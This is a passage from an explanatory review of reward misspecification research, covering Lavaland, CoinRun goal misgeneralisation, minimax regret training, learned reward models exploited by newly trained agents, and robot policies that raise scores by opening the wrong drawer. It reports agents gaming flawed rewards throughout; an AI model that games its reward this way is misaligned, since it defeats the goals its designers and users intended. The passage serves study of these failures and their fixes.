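A robot that maximises expected reward can still drive into lava even when it accounts for its uncertainty about the lava weight. Suppose each dirt cell gives a reward of −0.1, the target gives 1, and there is no discounting. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, so it returns 0.6 plus the lava weight. A detour over eight dirt cells returns 0.2. If the robot considers lava weights of −2, 0 and 2 equally likely, the direct route returns 0.6 on average, so the robot chooses it over the detour.

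The method therefore samples candidate rewards and scores each route by its lowest reward under any of them. The direct route now scores −1.4 and the detour 0.2, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot would also go round a pot of gold. Its calculation depends only on how much the candidate rewards differ, not on what lava is actually worth, so it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The negative default in the corridor likewise discouraged both the short cut and the false goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

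When planning, the robot can look for the worst candidate reward function once for a whole route or separately at each step. Searching at each step was much more robust. The researchers attributed this to the limited sample of candidates, since a step-by-step search can use a different candidate to assign a low reward to each terrain, whereas a whole-route search needs a single candidate that assigns a low reward to every terrain.

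The worst case also depends on where zero is set. If the robot measures every route relative to the detour, the detour always scores 0, and any other route has a worst-case score below 0 unless it is at least as good as the detour under every candidate reward function. The reference point thus acts as a default choice. Of the three reference points tested, the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a route similar to those in training.

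### What happened in Lavaland

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared robots using their method with one that took the designer's reward literally.

The Lavaland experiment has four versions. In the simplest, the robot has a feature that detects lava, but lava never appeared in the designer's tests. In the second, the robot has two sensors that agree about every cell in training, but in the test maps lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Rewards based on either sensor fit training equally well, so a robot that plans for the worst of these candidate rewards heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

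The other two versions have no lava detector. The robot receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and the designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fits a linear formula to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, or trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigns the rewards to those labels.

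The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one in the first two versions, and the results with the linear formula were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates without giving exact figures, on scales that run to 40% for the versions with detectors and 80% for those without.

All the methods did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so it gives each lava cell another label, and one cell mislabelled as the target is enough to attract the robot. The inference also becomes harder, because a weighted sum of the 50 numbers alone has to account for behaviour that was based on labels.

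That dependence on weighted sums seriously limits the method outside grid worlds. The method can make the robot cautious about lava only if its candidates include something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, three weights might not be enough to express Alice's preferences, and planning for the worst candidate could make the robot avoid the wrong things.

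### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong behaviour

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a failure that can occur even when the reward is correct. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The obstacles varied between levels but the coin's position didn't, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end were the same throughout training.

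The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It usually ignored the coin, though it sometimes ran into the coin on the way.

Those accidents make the failure rate hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that switched randomly between moving right and two diagonal variants got it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate alone doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 percentage points plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the coin was behind the agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall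 indefinitely.

The CoinRun reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was what the designers wanted in both the training and the test levels. An agent that runs past the coin gets nothing from the reward it was trained with, whereas a robot that drives through lava scores well on the reward Alice gave it. Koch and colleagues use this difference to separate the two kinds of failure. Training adjusts a policy using the rewards it receives, and in the training levels a policy of going right received all of them.

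Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels, so that going right no longer reliably earned the reward in those levels. They counted how often an agent reached the end without the coin, separately from how often it died or got stuck. When only 2% of the levels had a random coin, agents reached the end without it about a third as often as before, and this failure became rarer as the share rose.

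When training gives no such evidence, the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines which rival the agent follows. In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, so it had generalised by colour. Brown and Young also trained maze agents to find coloured shapes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A designer who knew only that both sets of agents had succeeded in training could not have predicted either result.

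### Generating the rival rewards

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles inverse reward design. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, uses images from 50 of the new levels, without rewards, to produce two reward functions that fit the training data but diverge on the new images. In CoinRun, these corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

An agent trained on the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. If a person looked at one picture for each reward and picked the right reward, an agent trained on it got the coin in 71.70% of the levels.

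Averaging helped here but not in the lava example because the two CoinRun goals are compatible. The agent can collect the coin and then continue to the end, and the average reward function rewards both. On the direct route in Lavaland, the candidate reward functions conflict over whether the agent should enter a given cell, and the conflict is not visible in their average.

The algorithm's owners reported these results, which cover only one game. The method needs images from the new levels to find the disagreement, so anyone who had only the original levels couldn't have used it to detect the problem.

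### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

Nothing in the original CoinRun levels distinguished the two goals, but in other cases training provides weak evidence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a grid world where collecting an apple gave a reward of 1 and colliding with a monster gave a reward of −1. Shields gave no reward, but each could destroy one monster. Monsters were nearly always present during the 25-step training runs, so collecting shields first worked well. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step runs had experienced monster-free periods, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step runs.

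*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how rare the evidence has to be. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the rival goal loses more than C of the true return. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the true goal.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the rival everywhere loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this one. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C = 0.8, the same policy's average loss there is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

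In general, if the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the rival goal is no larger than the permitted shortfall ε, some acceptable policy pursues the rival goal in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Training may not find it, because inductive bias could still favour the true goal.

Minimising worst-case regret removes this possibility. Regret is the true return a policy loses compared with the best policy. In effect, an adversary sees the policy and chooses the levels where its regret is highest. The goal of training is then to find the policy that does best against this adversary, rather than the one that does best on average over a fixed mix of levels.

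If the policy can see which level it is in, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the policy that lost more than 0.8 in distinguishing levels is no longer acceptable, however rare those levels were in the original data.

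Using regret instead of return matters when some levels are impossible. Every policy gets a return of 0 in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that minimised return could pick that maze every time and teach the agent nothing. The regret is also 0, because no policy could have done better. An adversary that seeks high regret therefore has no reason to pick that maze.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the adversary finds the worst ones. If the adversary falls short of this, the bound loosens in proportion to the shortfall. If the policy can't see everything about the level, the bound must also include regret that no policy could avoid.

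Above all, the method needs the correct reward in the distinguishing levels. CoinRun provides it, because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. In Lavaland, Alice's reward lacks the necessary penalty for lava, so an adversary that used it to calculate regret could train the robot to take the direct route through the lava more reliably.

### Testing the worst-case method

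Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. The standard method, domain randomisation, trains on levels drawn from a fixed mix. With this method, the agent pursued the right goal only when a substantial share of the levels were distinguishing.

| Game | True goal | Rival goal | Share needed by the standard method |
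|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore no general threshold.

They compared this with two ways of approximating the adversary. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to the stored levels, so it can produce many similar levels from one of them. Each method used either the exact best possible return, found by solving the maze with a graph algorithm, or an estimate based on the best return the agent had achieved in that level.

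When 1% of the levels in the first game had the cheese away from the corner, every version of the regret method learned to go to the cheese, while the standard method still failed to. ACCEL with exact regret still worked in all three games at every nonzero share of atypical levels tested, down to one in 100,000. This is encouraging evidence for the theory, but calculating exact regret requires an exact solution to every training level, which a designer will seldom have.

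The less powerful versions failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never found. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented the failure in some runs even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, because the changes supplied them.

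Estimated regret had another weakness in the keys and chests game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so keys were the bottleneck and picking up every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so its best past result underestimated the possible return. This made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passed over the levels that the agent most needed. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in this game than the standard method.

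### Does the agent have a goal at all?

A policy needn't contain a reward function or anything else recognisable as a goal. The CoinRun agent may just have a habit of pressing right. Finding a reward that fits its behaviour wouldn't show otherwise, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Such a reward exists even for an agent that spins in circles, so a fitting reward is not enough to show that an agent has a goal.

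Koch and colleagues answer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. The description "it runs to the end of the level" predicts the agent's behaviour in thousands of levels it has not yet seen. A reward that just lists the agent's own actions predicts nothing, because one would have to know the actions already to write the list.

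Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour and say explicitly that the model needs no internal representation of a goal. Their definition still excludes some failures. They tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed the bot competently and kept collecting penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The definition excludes this second failure because no goal usefully describes what the agent did, whereas the goal of following its partner describes the first failure well.

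The definition also covers systems without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems. Each problem had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. None of the examples had shown a problem that could be answered without asking a question.

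A 2022 version of the CoinRun study makes the predictive test more exact. It compares how well two families of models explain an agent's path. Goal-seekers head for some square, while devices respond to what is in front of them by a fixed rule. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.0674 for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths themselves, so the results test the measure and don't show how trained agents behave. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

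Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. If an agent has consistent preferences, some set of scores for the objects should predict its choices, using the same formula that the standard model of comparisons applies to returns.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, so training didn't require their choices to fit any such formula.

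The scores also depended on the order of training. Brown and Young found that after training on a second object, an agent kept some of its preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Swapping the order could change the final preferences considerably, so the last reward used in training isn't enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

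This supports the behavioural reply but doesn't show that the agents store the scores anywhere, which may not matter for predicting what a policy will do in a new level. But a description based on test results can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in those tests. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training. In 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level and highest just before the wall, while the coin made no discernible difference. With a solid wall, "go right" and "reach the wall" predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor carried on through it on all 114 occasions when the agent reached it.

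## Learned rewards reused in gridworlds and simulated robots

It is hard to say whether the CoinRun agent had a reward function inside it. A learned reward model is itself a reward function, so researchers can check its scores on any situation, including ones absent from training. They can also freeze it and train a new agent on it. These two tests can give different results. Agents sometimes learn good policies from reward models whose scores are badly wrong, and terrible policies from models that pass every accuracy test.

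### A network that learned "no goal in sight"

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a neural network to predict rewards in a small gridworld. For each move, the network received two 11 × 11 greyscale images, showing the grid before and after. A goal block appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network learned from these true rewards, on moves made by an expert policy, so the data contained no human error.

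The network's outputs closely matched the true reward on moves of this kind. The researchers then measured how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the image from before the move hardly mattered. This was odd because the environment's own code uses both images. It finds the goal in the first and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which was to give the reward when no goal block is visible after the move. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so in training the goal block was out of sight exactly when the agent had reached it.

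They tested the guess with images they made by hand.

| Hand-made situation | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | A large negative number |

The last row suggests that the network subtracted something for each visible goal. Training had only one goal, so this would have given the same result as checking whether a goal was visible.

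The next world had a goal in both corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 everywhere else, but the network gave about 0 and slightly less than 0, respectively. Surprisingly, policies trained there on the network's outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

The likely reason is that reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else the agent could do. If reaching it ends the run, the agent stops receiving negative rewards, and if the run continues, the goal is where the reward is least negative. The rewards had mostly shifted downward, much as if a negative constant had been added to every reward in the corridor, which only gave the agent a reason to finish.

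Michaud and colleagues also imagined a world where the network's errors would change which behaviour scores highest. It contains an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. With no goal visible, the network would output about 1, so an agent trained on that output would head for the object and get a true return of 0. The previous world was also new to the network, and the network's values were wrong there too, but the same behaviour happened to score highest anyway.

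Comparing reward values is a poor way to predict behaviour. Scaling a reward function by a positive constant changes its values but not its optimal policies, and a small change that swaps the scores of the best and second-best states can alter the optimal policy completely.

The same study found a similar pattern in Atari games. In Seaquest, the on-screen score changes in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward from the score alone. In Breakout, the score updates one step late, and the network relied mostly on the position of the ball. Hiding the score did not change the network's outputs in Breakout but made them much noisier in Seaquest. With the score hidden, a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still earned a return of 540, which was 58% of the 934 earned by training on the true reward. With the score visible, the learned reward produced a return of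 712, or 41% of the true reward's 1,746, so hiding the feature that the reward model depended on most did not widen the relative gap.

Some differences in value are harmless because they come from potential shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to remove these before inspecting a reward. Their method searches for the potential Φ that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, for example by pushing most of its values towards 0. When they added shaping to a simple gridworld reward, the method recovered something close to the original. When they applied it to rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations, the results stayed noisy. They concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards, but this doesn't show which errors would change a policy.

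### Accurate on the test set, wrong about the task

Researchers usually check a reward model learned from comparisons by measuring how often it picks the preferred trajectory in pairs it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this check can reveal little. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, each on 52,326 computer-generated preferences, and then used those models to train policies. The tasks were moving the tip of a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

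| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the policies doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher return than the good policy under that reward (277 versus 124), but a much lower true return (−27 versus 129).

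The feeding robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data, where the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions shrink together. The learned reward increased as the signed difference fell, and this difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, becoming negative behind it. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head than for feeding them.

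The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, so the spoon was rarely behind the head. Like the average error ε in the coverage bound, accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to how the reward will handle a policy that makes rare behaviour common. Tien and colleagues measured this shift in behaviour and found that it was much larger when the reward model's input included irrelevant features, such as the arm's joint speeds in Reacher. Removing those features greatly improved the policies, but the designer has to know which features are irrelevant.

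### Training a second agent on a frozen reward

The test of training a new agent on a finished reward model goes back to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Agents learned nine Atari games from demonstrations and from comparisons of short clips, and the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

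The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. With live feedback, an annotator can mark down such behaviour as soon as the agent starts to show it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback.

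McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) expanded this short experiment into a separate study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips for comparison. The *relearner* is a new, randomly initialized agent trained afterwards on the frozen reward. Researchers had mostly reported how well the sampler did. A good sampler is enough only if the goal is a policy for the same environment and nobody needs to reuse the reward with a different agent or a better training algorithm.

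Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 computer-generated comparisons of 50-step clips. The researchers varied the total number of steps the sampler could train for, from 1 million to 8 million. At each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, for a total of 50 relearners.

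With the same number of comparisons, a larger training budget raised the sampler's true return but produced a worse reward function, which lowered the relearner's true return.

A sampler with 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of the clips it supplies for comparison show good running. A sampler with 1 million steps supplies clips ranging from stumbling to sprinting. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model trained on the 8-million-step sampler's clips overfits to good running and learns too little about the intermediate stages. The sampler had already passed through those stages, but a relearner starts from random movement and needs a reward that scores a slightly better attempt above a poor one.

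They did not test this explanation directly, and the effect isn't universal. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, a larger budget did not noticeably harm the relearners. The learned rewards drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores shaping and scale, but here too behaviour changed little, and the policies trained on them were no worse. The researchers suggest that a sampler in such a simple world either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

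Training on a frozen reward model doesn't always fail. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a comparison in which agents continued training on a frozen reward model. In only one run, the predicted return rose far above any true return the agent could have achieved, while its true performance collapsed. The average across runs barely changed, so an evaluation that trains only one or two agents on a frozen reward model could easily miss this failure.

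### Two rooms and five networks

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows more directly how a learned reward can fail in unvisited places. The world was a 20 × 20 grid split in half by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers learned to stay there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room, and the reward network's scores there were largely unconstrained.

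Some of the scores were too high. If a single outside cell scores higher than every cell in the inside room, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that cell and stay there. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return close to zero.

The researchers then trained five networks on resampled versions of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about as well as before, so an evaluation of samplers alone would have shown no benefit from the extra networks.

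Averaging helps because the best policy goes to the cell with the largest error. Suppose each network's errors in the 200 outside cells were independent and normally distributed around zero. The largest of the 200 would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest error to about 1.2 of the original standard deviations. If that is too small to raise any outside cell's predicted reward above the inside room's, the agent stays inside.

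Real networks don't make fully independent errors, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. For example, five networks trained on the feeding data could all learn the signed difference. Ensembles of language-model reward models, which the next section covers, may have the same problem. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that it's unclear whether the same mechanism caused the failures in Atari. Fixes that worked at this scale may not work at a larger one.

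### Repairing a designer's reward

These reward models started from nothing and had to learn every part of the task from data. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a designer has written and learn only a correction:

repaired reward = designer's reward + g(s, a, s′)

Ideally g changes the reward only on transitions that the designer got wrong. The comparisons alone don't require this, so the method adds two penalties to the usual training objective. The first keeps the correction small on both trajectories in a pair that the designer's reward already ranks correctly. The second applies to pairs ranked wrongly and keeps the correction small on the preferred trajectory, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the score of the worse one. This suits reward functions that score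 some loophole too highly, which the researchers consider the common case. The penalties fade as training continues, so that the method can still correct other kinds of error.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy. The researchers tested this in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and in a gridworld where the agent must water tomatoes. They generated the preferences by computer from the true return, using 361 per round for the gridworld and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced much better policies than every rival method in all the environments except traffic, where it matched the best rival.

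In the tomato world, a reward learned from scratch fit its training data but failed to capture the task. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favored the trajectory that visited more tomato cells, one competing method had learned to reward being in a tomato cell. This reward fits those comparisons, but the policy that maximizes it finds one tomato and stays there.

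Another competing method also learned a correction to the designer's reward, which gave the agent too much reward for visiting a sprinkler. But it compared only trajectories from its own policies. These all passed three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, so the correction raised the reward around those three. No comparison involved the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, and more rounds didn't help.

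The reference policy supplies the missing variety, and it doesn't have to perform well. Replacing it with a randomly initialised policy left the results largely unchanged, which suggests that the states it visits are what matters. But the designer's reward does have to carry some information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network in the tomato world, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance.

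In the relearner test, new policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible return in the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations. Training for longer than the repair process had used gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance in the insulin task eventually deteriorated. The repair had corrected the loopholes that policies found within a certain number of training steps, and a policy that trained for much longer could apparently still find others.

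### New objects for a learned robot reward

More comparisons help only if someone can collect them before the robot encounters the new situation. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and changes its input. If a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class and then encounters modelling clay, the method represents the clay as if it were the paintbrush in the reward function's input.

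This requires deciding which objects count as alike. A language model, GPT-4o, first compares the user's demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes and writes down the intent that seems to separate them, such as "pack art supplies". It then uses that intent to match each new object to a training object with the same role or to a distractor category. The robot's position and other continuous measurements stay the same, and the frozen reward function scores the translated trajectory.

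The researchers tested the method on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, split into separate training and test sets. In each scene, they measured how often the translated reward picked the trajectory the user would prefer from each of 250 test pairs. The method improved on the next best alternative by 20% in the two harder tasks, packing a bag and storing items in a drawer, and by 7% in the two simpler ones. Matching objects by appearance confused a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by name confused it with a toothbrush. A language model that matched objects without first inferring the intent missed many relevant objects.

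The demonstrations still don't determine the intended goal. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first includes modelling clay. The language model resolves this ambiguity with an inductive bias about what people usually mean. That bias is probably better than a small reward function's response to an unfamiliar object, but it can still lead to the wrong level of generality. Amin, Dennler and Bobu note that the method cannot yet detect when it is uncertain and ask the user.

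Their evidence also comes from using the reward to choose between trajectories, which is an easier test than using it to train a policy. Even in the trials with a physical Franka arm, the reward only had to rank a few candidate trajectories, each moving a different object. Tien and colleagues found reward models that ranked trajectories almost perfectly but failed when a policy optimised them.

### When success and a specific failure rise together

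Recent robot rewards often come from large vision models that evaluate from video whether the robot followed its instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained to assemble a nut using only rewards from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the model often labelled attempts successful too early.

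In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to spot because it passes the usual checks. They told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and fine-tuned its policy on scores from Robometer, a visual reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training.

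| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate or the overall accuracy of the scores would miss that Robometer could barely tell a success from an opened upper drawer. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was an opened upper drawer, where chance is 50%. The average was higher because in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

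The researchers explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, here the policy before training. The best policy then gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to

π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Early in optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the overall average. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so successes and wrong-drawer failures should both become more common at nearly the same rate.

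The averages imply a mean score of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored exactly the mean for its type and 1/β were 2, the formula would raise successes from 17% to roughly 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to roughly 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% and 25%. A close match isn't guaranteed, because the formula describes an ideal optimum and real fine-tuning can also create new behaviour.

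Unlike the robot that never visited the cellar, this policy was already opening the wrong drawer before training, and training less than doubled how often it did so. The damage didn't require a large coverage ratio, because the reward model was badly wrong about something fairly common. Stronger optimisation can also produce the more familiar kind of overoptimisation. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined the robot's movements. In both runs of one configuration, the selector settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

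Rewarding predicted progress at each step didn't solve the problem. Robometer's published training recipe does this and ends the attempt when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, but it raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points. A wrong drawer sliding open looks like progress in every frame, so scoring more often repeats the error.

Luo and colleagues used the formula to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the target, and the researchers compared the scores of those two outcomes. The formula predicted trouble in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it reduced them from 18% to zero. The check was right in all nine studies,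 seven of which were predicted in advance. It needs between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Someone also has to know which failure to look for and label it.

To repair the reward, they used the simulator to put every object the instruction didn't mention back where it started, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score those. The upper drawer then appears in its starting position however far the robot opened it. On the initial policy's attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A cruder rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed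 because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

The reset requires a simulator during training, but the benefit carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on the original Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, and those trained on the re-rendered scores did so 10.8% of the time. Their success rates were almost the same, at 17.5% and 18.3%.

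## Twenty-five reward models with equal accuracy, and what optimising them does

Averaging five networks helped the gridworld agents because the networks made different mistakes about the room that the comparisons barely covered. Reward models for chatbots start from a pretrained language model, and those that start from the same one may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by training 225 reward models, 25 for each combination of task and model size, and comparing their scores before and after optimisation.

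### Fitting scores to choices

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes a pretrained language model and adds an output that gives a single number. The network reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). The developer then trains it on pairs in which a person preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻. Under the standard model of comparisons, with the labeller's reliability absorbed into the scale of the scores, the probability of that choice is

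1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer either one is 50%. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total log-probability of the choices people made. Each pair raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, most strongly when the network ranks the pair incorrectly.

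The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor which response scores highest.

The constant does cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose model A scores two responses 1 and 0, while model B scores them 10 and 12. Taking the lower score for each response gives 1 and 0, so B has no influence because its constant is larger. Taking the median has the same problem, but taking the mean doesn't, because the models' constants combine into a single constant. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls their average towards zero.

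### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

The researchers pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, again changing only the seed, on each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The first two tasks used human preferences, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another.

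The table shows the average accuracy of each group of 25 on held-out data, with the standard deviation.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
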